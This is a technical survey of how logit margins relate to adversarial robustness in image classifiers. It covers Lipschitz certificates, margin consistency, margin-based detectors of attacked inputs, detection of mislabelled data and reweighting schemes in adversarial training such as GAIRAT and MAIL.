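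One remedy is to limit the Lipschitz constant by design. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does, so L = 1 and the L2 radius is the logit margin divided by √2. Rescaling cannot inflate the margins without breaking the constraint, so a larger margin means a larger guaranteed radius. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can produce certified radii that are correct but close to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues address this by adjusting the margin to each wrong class during training, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recounts. But Kanai and colleagues note that several certified defences based on margins and Lipschitz constants, including Tsuzuku's, were less robust against actual attacks than adversarial training.

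### The gradient norm as a substitute

For networks without such a design, Kanai and colleagues replace each Lipschitz constant with the size of the logit's gradient at x. The gradient lists how fast z_k changes with each pixel value. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, is the slope against an L∞ perturbation at that point, just as the sum of the absolute weights is for a linear logit. The largest such norm over all inputs equals the Lipschitz constant:

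L_k = sup over x of ‖∇z_k(x)‖_1

The substitute test flags a sample if

ℓ_LM(x, y) > −( max_k ‖∇z_k(x)‖_1 + ‖∇z_y(x)‖_1 ) ε

It requires one backward pass per class, so ten for a CIFAR-10 image and 100 for a CIFAR-100 image.

The gradient norm at one point never exceeds the Lipschitz constant. The threshold computed from it is therefore at or below the true one, and Kanai and colleagues prove that every sample flagged in this way is potentially misclassified. A potentially misclassified sample may still not be flagged, because the logits may change slowly at x but quickly a short distance away.

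A single ReLU is enough to show this. Suppose that when one pixel value moves a distance t from x, the true-class logit is 0.5 − 50 · max(0, t − 0.01) and the only wrong-class logit stays at 0. Both logits have zero gradient at x, so the threshold is zero and the margin of 0.5 passes. But the true-class logit falls to zero at t = 0.02, which is within 8/255 ≈ 0.031. With the actual constant of 50 for the true class, the threshold is at least 50 × 8/255 ≈ 1.57, so the sample fails the correct test.

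Passing the gradient test therefore does not certify that a sample is robust. The number of samples that fail is a lower bound on the number of potentially misclassified samples, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of non-robust samples. The failing samples can include robust ones, such as the image with a margin of 0.5 in the linear example, and omit vulnerable ones, such as the image in the ReLU example. Kanai and colleagues use the share of samples that fail as an empirical measure for comparing training methods. A flat region around the data is a particular concern for such comparisons because it can both weaken PGD and lower the estimated threshold.

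### A margin buffer for changes in the logits

Lipschitz constants are less useful when no norm naturally measures the size of a perturbation, such as a typo in a question. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead states a condition directly on the logits. If the logit margin at x is above γ and every logit changes by less than γ/2 between x and x', the prediction at x' is still correct. The true class's logit falls by less than γ/2 and any other logit rises by less than γ/2, so the margin shrinks by less than γ and stays positive.

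A Lipschitz constant can establish that the logits change so little. In the three-class example, no logit can change by more than 12 × 8/255 ≈ 0.38 within the ball, so a margin above 0.75 is enough. This is slightly stricter than the earlier threshold of 0.69 because it allows the true-class logit to change as fast as the fastest one.

Li and colleagues use the buffer γ to fine-tune language models on multiple-choice questions and the CLIP model on image classification. Their method penalises the probability that a model gives to wrong answers, mainly on perturbed examples whose margin is below γ. The theory behind the method applies the γ/2 condition to changes in the model's weights. It assumes that, on the same perturbed input, the logits of most models with slightly different weights stay within γ/2 of those of the average model. It does not limit how far the logits move when the input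 changes.

In the experiments, Li and colleagues set γ to the 25th percentile of the margins on perturbed validation examples, since raw margins vary across models and tasks. A percentile adjusts for scale, because multiplying the logits by 5 also multiplies γ by 5. But it doesn't measure how far a perturbation can move the logits, so a margin above this γ does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Taken literally, the rule also makes γ negative whenever a model gets more than a quarter of these examples wrong, although the theory requires γ to be at least zero.

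The results are consistent with the logit margin being a useful training signal but not a guarantee of robustness. On language models, worst-class accuracy under perturbation rose in 16 of 18 comparisons, though many of the gains were smaller than the standard deviation across three runs. On DTD, a dataset of texture photographs, worst-class accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 was 0% both with and without the method.

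### Detecting attacked inputs by their margins

The inequality behind the guarantee also limits how confident a classifier can be in the wrong label after an attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use this limit to reject suspicious inputs. They work with q(x), the gap between the two largest logits.

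Suppose an attacker changes the prediction from class a at a clean input x to class b at x̂ = x + δ. At x, the difference z_a − z_b is at least q(x). At x̂ it is at most −q(x̂), because b now leads every other class by at least q(x̂). The perturbation has therefore changed the difference by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, the change cannot exceed cL‖δ‖, where c is √2 for the L2 norm and 2 for the L∞ norm. Hence

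q(x̂) ≤ cL‖δ‖ − q(x)

The larger the margin at the clean input, the smaller the margin that the attacker can reach in the wrong class.

A deployed detector has only the input it receives, so it cannot compute q(x). But q(x) is never negative, so the detector can reject every input whose gap is below cLε. If the constant is valid and there are no ties, this catches every perturbation of size at most ε that changes the prediction, whichever attack produced it. The detector also rejects clean inputs with small gaps, namely those whose guaranteed radius, q/(cL), is below ε.

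Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network. The detector caught all successful attacks at every L2 radius tested. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. A detector based on SortNet's own certified radii rejected more clean images, for example 59.0% at 0.3. But q < cLε and q/(cL) < ε are the same condition, so the improvement must come from a difference in how the two detectors compute the margin, the constant or the radius, not from the new inequality.

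No useful global constant is available for ordinary pretrained networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a separate constant for each input. They perturb the input and divide the change in the margin by the distance moved, with a correction for c and ε. On VGG16, a standard convolutional network, their simpler detector rejected every successful attack they tried on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, along with 29.5% of clean images. For 76.4% of the attacked images, the estimate was also large enough to satisfy the conditions of a formal certificate. But checking those conditions requires the original clean image, so users of a deployed detector cannot determine which of its rejections have a certificate.

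The certified share also depends heavily on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to produce a large margin in the wrong class, the detector still rejected every successful attempt at this radius, but the certified share fell to 9.0%. Using the largest of several estimates raised that share to 98.0%. It also raised the share on the ordinary attacks from 76.4% to 93.5%, and it increased the rejection rate on clean images by two percentage points.

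Adversarial training made the detectors much more practical. At ε = 0.5, a second detector, which also uses a nearby point with a high margin, rejected 93.6% of clean images on the standard VGG16 and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger clean margins. But the detector compares margins with an estimate of how fast they change, so logits that change more slowly would also lower the rejection rate. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the rejection rates alone.

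The detectors perform far worse against L∞ perturbations. On the standard VGG16 at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius, the second detector caught all the attacks but rejected 90.5% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the much larger Lipschitz constants under the L∞ norm, which raise the margin required to accept a clean image.

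## What a margin near zero says about a single sample

When ℓ_LM is zero, the true class and the strongest wrong class have equal logits. The definition does not imply that a sample with a value near zero lies close to the decision boundary in input space or is hard to learn, though people often infer both.

A sample with a tiny margin can still be far from the decision boundary if the logits change slowly around it. Whether a sample is hard to learn depends on how its margin develops during training. A margin near zero at one checkpoint could have been there for 100 epochs or could be rising quickly.

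A large positive value is worse than one near zero. At ℓ_LM = +0.1, the network narrowly misclassifies the sample, and a slight change to the weights may correct it. At +8, the network misclassifies the sample by a wide margin. If that value comes from a PGD example, the ball around the clean image contains an input that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

### Margin consistency

The Lipschitz guarantee turns a margin into a radius, but it requires a bound on how fast the logits change. A less demanding use of the margin is to rank samples and pick out the most fragile decisions. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x_1 and x_2,

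d_in(x_1) ≤ d_in(x_2) exactly when d_out(x_1) ≤ d_out(x_2)

Here d_in is the input margin and d_out is the label-free gap between the two largest logits.

Margin consistency is provably necessary and sufficient for detecting non-robust samples with a threshold on the logit margin, d_out. If a network is margin-consistent, for every ε there is a threshold λ such that the samples with d_out ≤ λ are exactly those with an input margin of at most ε. Conversely, if such a threshold exists for every ε, the network is margin-consistent (leaving ties aside).

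For a given ε, we can set λ to the logit margin of the non-robust sample with the largest input margin. Samples with a smaller logit margin also have a smaller input margin, so they are non-robust too, while those with a larger logit margin have a larger input margin and are therefore robust.

For the converse, suppose the two margins rank some pair of samples differently. For example, suppose x_1 has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 1, while x_2 has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 2. At ε = 8/255 only x_2 is non-robust, but any logit margin threshold high enough to flag x_2 also flags x_1.

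The theorem requires a threshold for every ε, but detecting non-robust samples at a single radius, such as ε = 8/255, requires only one. At that radius, it doesn't matter how the logit margin orders two robust samples or two non-robust ones. It can therefore detect non-robust samples well there even if it ranks many pairs incorrectly.

A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network margin-consistent. If the logit gap has a constant of 10, samples with input margins of 0.02 and 0.04 can have logit margins of at most 0.2 and 0.4. The actual values could be 0.15 and 0.05, which reverses the order without violating either limit.

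### How well logit margins rank test images

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, nearly all trained for L∞ robustness and most from RobustBench. They estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images by running FAB, the minimal-perturbation attack from AutoAttack, with no limit on perturbation size. As a check, they compared the share of test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated input margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

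They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the logit margin ordered about 84% to 92% of pairs correctly. The exceptions were the network that Ding and colleagues trained with their MMA method, at 0.28, and a 2023 network by Xu and colleagues, at 0.43.

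The table gives detection results at ε = 8/255 for these two networks and three others. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so 50% is chance. The last column shows how many robust images a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the non-robust ones. The pseudo-margin is a learned replacement for the logit margin, described below.

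| Network | Score | Kendall τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
| Best detector on CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Best detector on CIFAR-100 | Logit margin | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
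| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The logit margin also ranked images well in other settings. For five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images, τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

These rankings hold within a network, but the scale of the margins differs greatly between networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks without the two exceptions, the threshold that catches 95% of non-robust images ranges from 1.20 to 11.04, so a logit margin of 5 is far above the threshold on one network and less than half of it on another. What counts as "near zero" therefore has to be measured for each network.

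Ngnawé and colleagues show that this calibration takes relatively few attacks. They estimate input margins for a random subset of the test images, choose the logit threshold that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy, and apply it to the whole test set. The estimated robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks, though the estimates for the two exceptions were poor.

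The results do not apply directly to histograms such as those of Kanai and colleagues. Ngnawé and colleagues used clean test images and the gap from the predicted class, whereas the histograms mostly use PGD-perturbed training images and the gap from the true class. Because the detector uses the predicted class, it can rate a misclassified image as robust even though the image's ℓ_LM is positive.

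### Why the ranking works on some networks

A deep classifier usually consists of a feature extractor h, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those features into logits. In feature space the boundary between two classes is flat, so the distance to it has a simple formula. If w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights of the predicted class i and another class j, the distance is

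(z_i(x) − z_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where the norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures distance. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the smallest of these distances is proportional to the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found that real networks come close enough to this. Using the exact feature-space distance instead of the logit margin changed τ by at most 0.04.

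The remaining question is whether a distance in feature space reflects a distance between images. One hypothesis is that margin consistency occurs when the feature map h is locally an isometry, preserving distances near each image up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. For the logit margin to rank images across the dataset by their distance from the boundary, this factor also has to be similar for different images. If h stretched distances tenfold around one image and twofold around another, the first could have the larger logit margin while being closer to the boundary.

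Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features and those of its closest adversarial example. This distance correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin. The correlations fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that h preserves distances in general, because they involve only one perturbation per image.

Both exceptions come from methods that train the network to enlarge input margins directly. Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the first network to Wu and colleagues in their main results table, but correctly attribute it to Ding and colleagues in their text and a later table. An L2 network that appears to come from the same MMA method has a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9%, which suggests that such training does not always break the link between the two margins. Two L∞ networks are too few to separate the effect of the training objective from other choices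 in their training.

Robust accuracy does not indicate which networks are margin-consistent. Xu and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the comparison, but it ranks images much less well than the ordinary adversarially trained network, which has a robust accuracy of 36.9%.

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the features. They used 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated, holding back 1,000 for validation. The pseudo-margin raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, so the features contain information about the input margin that the logit margin does not capture. But the detectors still flag a third to a half of all robust images, and training them requires attacking thousands of images first.

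Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that margin consistency might disappear if training continues long after the network fits all its training data. In this phase, the features of each class tend to shrink toward a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every image in a class would have the same logit margin, whatever its distance from the boundary. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the small remaining differences between images make the ranking possible.

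### Small margins as training weights in pathology

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. Their networks classify each slide by its main growth pattern, using 203,226 small patches from 143 slides. During training they multiply the loss of each slide by

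ω(x) = 1 + γ σ( (τ_m − d_out(x)) / κ )

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, τ_m is a margin threshold (unrelated to Kendall's τ), γ sets the extra weight and κ sets how gradually it fades. With margins rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, take γ = 1, τ_m = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, all within the ranges that they searched. A slide with a margin of 0.1 then has a weight of 1.98, and one with a margin of 0.9 has a weight of 1.02.

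d_out measures the gap from the predicted class, so a slide that the network misclassifies very confidently also has a weight close to 1. The formula therefore emphasises undecided slides but not the worst errors. Using the signed margin from the true class would give both groups extra weight.

The evidence that these margins measure robustness is weak. Sabouri Rad and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data, but these are correlations between logit margins and distances to the boundary in feature space. Those two quantities would be proportional if the final layer's weight vectors were equally far apart, so the correlations mostly describe the final layer. The researchers did not attack the images to estimate input margins.

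Accuracy with a ResNet-101 network rose from 91.73% to 95.89%, a difference of about six of the 143 slides. The comparison also adds two other terms to the loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

### Large margins in steep neighbourhoods

If small margins reliably identified the samples that need attention, one could attack only those during adversarial training and avoid most of the computation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) propose this in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. In each batch, they use logit margins to select samples near the decision boundary, generate PGD examples for those alone, and train on the rest unperturbed. In a second version, they select samples whose gradients align with that of the whole batch. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report robustness comparable to or better than that of full adversarial training, with up to 50% less adversarial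 computation.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* argues that a margin is the wrong criterion because it describes the network at only one point. The paper's theorem states that for any values, however extreme, there is a classifier and a sample with a margin above the first value, a cross-entropy below the second and a local Lipschitz constant above the third. The proof constructs a classifier with two logits:

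z_1(x) = A − n⟨x − x_0, u⟩ and z_2(x) = 0

Here u is a unit vector, and the angle brackets measure how far x has moved from x_0 along u. At x_0 the margin is A and the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−A)), so a large A makes the cross-entropy small and the sample look safe. The first logit falls by n per unit of distance along u, so a large n makes that logit steep.

The theorem is correct, but it does little to show whether margins are useful on real networks. Steep logits alone do not make a label fragile. In the construction, the label changes at a distance of A/n. With A = 10, this distance is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 1,000, and the theorem allows both. Rescaling the logits of a non-constant network can also produce large margins, tiny losses and steep neighbourhoods.

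The logit gap in this construction also has the same slope everywhere. A sample's input margin is its logit margin divided by n, so ranking samples by logit margin also ranks them correctly by input margin. A counterexample to margin-based selection would need samples in the same network with similar logit margins but very different slopes. Such a network is easy to construct, but whether training produces one has to be tested. The two exceptions among the networks of Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does, while the other 30 suggest that adversarial training usually doesn't vary the slope enough to ruin the ranking.

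The proposed alternative, AGAT, scores each training image by how much its logits change under an augmentation T, a random alteration such as a horizontal flip, a shifted crop or an erased patch:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z(T(x))‖ / (‖x − T(x)‖ + η)

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AGAT then runs PGD only on the images with the highest scores. The score is at most the local Lipschitz constant if T(x) lies in the ball around x. At ε = 8/255 this condition usually fails, since flipping a photograph changes many pixel values by far more than 8 levels. The score then measures sensitivity to larger, more natural changes.

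The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD when each method attacks 20% of every batch. It also includes full adversarial training, which attacks every image. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Full adversarial training | Random 20% | Margin-based 20% | AGAT 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% |
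| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% |

Random selection is the relevant baseline, and margin-based selection beat it only on CIFAR-100. It did no better than random on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. This does not contradict the result of Ye and colleagues outright, because their saving of at most 50% suggests that they attacked a larger share of each batch.

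There are reasons to treat the table with caution. Full adversarial training reaches only 36% on CIFAR-10, whereas Kanai and colleagues measured 52.5% under PGD with 100 steps, so the networks may not have trained long enough to show what each method can do. The comparison relies on PGD alone, which can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for GAIRAT. The margin-based runs on CIFAR-10 took 100 minutes, compared with 19 for full adversarial training. Computing a margin needs only a forward pass, so selecting by margin should have made training faster. The slowdown may be due to a problem in the implementation of this baseline.

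In principle, neither the margin nor the steepness of the logits is enough by itself, because the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the steepness. Ye and colleagues select images by their margin, and AGAT selects them by an estimate of the steepness, so either method can select images that need no attention.

### Whether probing the neighbourhood adds information

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined the related question of whether a prediction's stability under mild changes helps identify errors. They altered each image in six ways (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and measured how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed.

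On clean data, this score detected misclassified images less well than the largest softmax probability in every family of networks tested. For standard convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

They explain the result with the kind of inequality behind the Lipschitz guarantee. A change to the image can change the predicted label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. The network's ordinary output already contains the margin, so extra passes through the network can add information only through this distance. But among images with the same margin, the distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

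The stability score was more useful when the network's confidence was distorted. At ε = 2/255, it separated clean images from PGD examples with an AUROC of 0.83. The largest softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.37, below 0.5 because the network tended to be more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones. An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade the score, though far fewer of those attacks succeed.

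These findings count against a general claim that probing the neighbourhood improves on the margin, but they do not refute AGAT, because Kalita and Singh predict whether an image's label is correct, while AGAT is meant to find images whose predicted class an attacker can change. A direct test would group images with similar logit margins, estimate their input margins with an attack such as FAB, and check whether the augmentation score predicts the differences in input margin within each group.

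The same inequality also gives a threshold below which a margin counts as small for ordinary image changes. Kalita and Singh compute √2 times the largest logit movement under the six operations for each image in a calibration set, and use a high quantile of these values as the threshold. With 999 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value. A new image passes if its logit margin is above the threshold, and the probability that it both passes and changes its label under one of the operations is at most 5%. The method requires no labels or Lipschitz constant, and the bound held in all 84 runs. The bound applies only if new images resemble the calibration images, and it does not cover an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

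### Worst-case and average robustness

The input margin measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but not how much of the ball has a different label. For example, if an image has two pixel values and a network changes its label when the first rises by more than ε/2, the input margin is ε/2 and 25% of the ball has the wrong label. If a second network changes the label only when both values rise by more than ε/2, the input margin is the same, but only 6.25% of the ball has the wrong label. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had to rise by that much, random noise would practically never change the label, but an attacker could still change it by raising every value by slightly more than ε/2.

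Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that two samples at the same distance from the boundary can have very different shares of unsafe inputs around them. Whether a network's features also reveal this share is an open question.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, measure the average case with the logit margin loss itself. They define probabilistic robustness at an image as the probability that ℓ_LM stays below zero when the perturbation is random:

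PR(x) = P( ℓ_LM(x + δ, y) < 0 )

In the two-pixel example, with every point in the ball equally likely, this is 75% for the first network and 93.75% for the second. Estimating it takes many random perturbations of each image, whereas computing the logit margin at x takes none.

Their training method generates several adversarial copies of an image and weights each in proportion to e^(−c·ℓ_CE), where ℓ_CE is the copy's cross-entropy and c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two copies with cross-entropies of 1 and 3 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method gives less weight to the most extreme perturbations, which ordinary adversarial training emphasises, and they report that it consistently improves probabilistic robustness. Which samples are most useful to emphasise may therefore depend on whether the threat is an attacker or random noise.

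*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses the expected total change in the class probabilities under a random perturbation. This value can be small even if a rare perturbation flips the label, and it can be large without any flips, for example if the probability of the true class often falls from 0.99 to 0.6.

### Why some samples keep small margins

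A training sample's margin can stay small because the image is ambiguous, its label is wrong, it belongs to a rare subtype, or the network lacks the capacity to fit it. These causes call for different responses, and the margin at a single checkpoint doesn't distinguish between them.

ℓ_LM is misleading when the label is wrong. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", a network that correctly recognises the bird has a positive ℓ_LM on it. Training then pushes the network to classify the photograph as a dog, and a large margin would mean that the network has memorised the wrong label.

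Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, detect such samples by following the margin over time. The gradient from the mislabelled bird pushes the network toward "dog", while the gradients from all the correctly labelled birds push it toward "bird". As a result, the margin for the assigned label stays low or negative for much of training. They average it over T epochs:

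AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [ z_y^(t)(x) − max over k ≠ y of z_k^(t)(x) ]

The area under the margin (AUM) is the negative of the average logit margin loss on the clean image. Correctly labelled images of common subjects, such as golden retrievers, tend to have a high AUM. Images of uncommon dog breeds have a lower AUM, and mislabelled images have the lowest.

The cutoff cannot simply be zero. After Pleiss and colleagues assigned wrong labels to 40% of the images in CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative AUM. They therefore create samples that they know to be mislabelled:

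1. Add an extra class to the network, and move a random 1/(K + 1) of the training images into it. For 50,000 images in ten classes, this is about 4,545 images.
2. Train until the first planned reduction in the learning rate, which is before the network starts to memorise difficult samples.
3. Find the 99th percentile of AUM among the images in the extra class.
4. Treat every other training image with an AUM at or below this value as mislabelled.
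5. Repeat with a different random selection to check the images that were in the extra class the first time.

With wrong labels on 40% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on all the data had a test error of 43.3%. Removing the detected images reduced the error to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. With wrong labels on 80%, the error after removal was still 45.6%, compared with 12.6% for a network trained only on the correctly labelled images.

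Removing images also helped on datasets without artificially added label errors. On CIFAR-100, removing 13% of the training images lowered the test error by 1.2 percentage points. On WebVision50, a set of images collected from the web, removing 17% lowered it by 1.6 points. The removed set probably includes ambiguous images as well as mislabelled ones. Pleiss and colleagues found both clearly mislabelled and inherently ambiguous images among those with the lowest AUM in MNIST and ImageNet.

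*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) uses the same statistic to find mislabeled samples when training models made of many small decision trees. It also describes a related approach that sorts samples into easy, ambiguous and hard to learn, based on how predictions change during training. An average can hide these changes. Margins of −3, 0 and 3 at three checkpoints have the same average as three margins of zero, although the model is improving only on the first sample.

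These results concern standard training on clean images. Under adversarial training, the margin at a PGD example can also be low because a correctly labelled image lies close to another class. If two training images with different labels differ by less than 2ε in every pixel value, their ε-balls overlap, and no network can classify both balls correctly. One would therefore have to recompute the cutoff from extra-class samples used in the same adversarial training.

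Rare subtypes cause the opposite problem, because their samples have small margins but are worth keeping. In the data of Sabouri Rad and colleagues, fewer than ten slides belonged to the micropapillary subtype, so they merged it with another for the analysis by subtype. A filter that removed the slides with the smallest margins might remove most of such a group while barely affecting overall accuracy. Sabouri Rad and colleagues also list causes unrelated to the tumour, including differences in staining and scanners, blur, tissue folds and pen marks. A slide also often contains several growth patterns but has only one label.

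Limited capacity affects many samples at once. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks could learn MNIST from clean images but not from PGD examples, so an image that is easy to learn in standard training can be difficult in adversarial training. Training a larger network is a simple test. If the margins of correctly labelled samples rise on both training and new images, capacity was probably part of the problem.

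### Checks before reweighting or removing samples

Before giving low-margin samples more weight, one should check their labels, since extra weight on a wrong label makes the network learn the mistake faster. The extra-class method of Pleiss and colleagues takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run and reduces the number of images to inspect by hand. Repeating the training with another random seed also helps, because a sample that is difficult in only one run may be difficult by chance rather than because of the image itself.

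If the purpose is robustness, the network should first pass a test of margin consistency. Estimating the input margins of a few hundred images is enough to get a rough value of τ and choose a threshold for that network. Each class should be tested separately. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the ranking held within every class on a strongly margin-consistent network, but its quality varied greatly between classes on a weakly consistent one. In that second case, reweighting by margin could favour some classes for reasons unrelated to their robustness.

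The weighting rule should treat close decisions and clear errors separately. A rule based on the signed margin from the true class can weight each group differently, whereas one based on the gap from the predicted class groups confident errors with the safest samples.

Removing samples requires counting how many come from each class and known subgroup, and a test set large enough to measure accuracy on the smallest of these groups. The fair comparison for either reweighting or removal is a run that does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen samples, with robustness tested using AutoAttack.

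## Comparing training methods by histograms of their margins

Several variants of adversarial training concentrate on samples near the decision boundary. Some give these samples more weight, and others choose a separate perturbation size for each sample. Kanai and colleagues call them importance-aware methods. Most of them are more robust than ordinary adversarial training against PGD but less robust against AutoAttack. In a 2023 ICML paper, Kanai and colleagues compared histograms of ℓ_LM over the training set to find out why.

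### Weighting samples by how easily PGD flips them

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced GAIRAT, argues for weighting training images unequally because networks have limited capacity. Standard image networks such as ResNet-18 can fit every clean training image, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training they still misclassify many PGD examples. Much larger networks reduce this error only slightly. The paper concludes that a network should use its capacity on the images whose predicted class an attacker can change most easily. As training progresses, more images become hard to attack, and they come to dominate training if all images are weighted equally.

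Cross-entropy already gives a larger loss to images near the decision boundary. The paper argues that explicit weights are still necessary, because a network trained on the worst perturbations learns to prevent large losses.

GAIRAT and MAIL both minimise a weighted cross-entropy on the PGD examples x'_n:

(1/N) Σ_n w_n ℓ_CE(z(x'_n), y_n)

The weights are rescaled so that they average one. GAIRAT computes them from κ, the number of PGD steps, out of T, at which the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly:

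w = [ 1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/T)) ] / 2

If λ is infinite, every weight is 1 and GAIRAT is ordinary adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues used this setting until epoch 50, because distances from the boundary mean little before the network has learned anything, and λ = 3 afterwards. With ten PGD steps, λ = 3 gives these weights before rescaling:

| Steps still correct (κ) | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
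|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

An image that survives all ten steps therefore has about 1/55 of the weight of one that PGD flips immediately.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that κ depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, PGD stopped making progress around the 14th of 50 steps and never flipped the label, so κ took its maximum value of 50 and the image looked safe. A version of PGD with momentum and adjustable steps flipped the label at the 15th step. A maximum κ therefore does not distinguish a robust image from one on which PGD got stuck. GAIRAT gives both kinds of image the smallest weight, so it can underweight images on which its attack is weak.

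### Weighting samples by their output probabilities

Wang and colleagues proposed MAIL to avoid this problem. MAIL computes the probability margin PM, the softmax probability of the true class minus the largest wrong-class probability, and sets

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(PM − β)))

The weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as PM rises past β, and γ controls how abruptly it falls. Computing PM on PGD examples gave slightly better results than computing it on clean images, so the method uses PGD examples.

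For MAIL combined with ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues report γ = 10 and β = −0.5, while Kanai and colleagues report the same γ but β = 0.5.

| Probability margin | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with β = −0.5 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Weight with β = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |

With β = −0.5, MAIL concentrates on samples that the network misclassifies confidently and gives very little weight to samples on the boundary, which get almost full weight with β = 0.5. Kanai and colleagues used the loss function from the original MAIL code, so the discrepancy may be only a difference in sign convention. Anyone who reimplements MAIL from the formula needs to check the sign convention.

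Wang and colleagues chose probabilities over logits because typical logit margins can differ greatly between classes, which makes samples from different classes hard to compare. When they replaced PM with the logit margin, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.6% to 49.2%. But γ and β mean something different for a quantity with no upper limit, so their settings could account for part of this drop.

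A much cruder rule, with a weight of 0.2 above the threshold and 0.8 below it, reached 50.3%, so the exact value of the margin seems to matter little. A hinge-shaped rule reached only 43.4%, but its weight as printed is max(0, γ(PM − β)), which gives the most weight to the safest samples and none to the most vulnerable. The low score is therefore not evidence against hinge-shaped weights that decrease with the margin.

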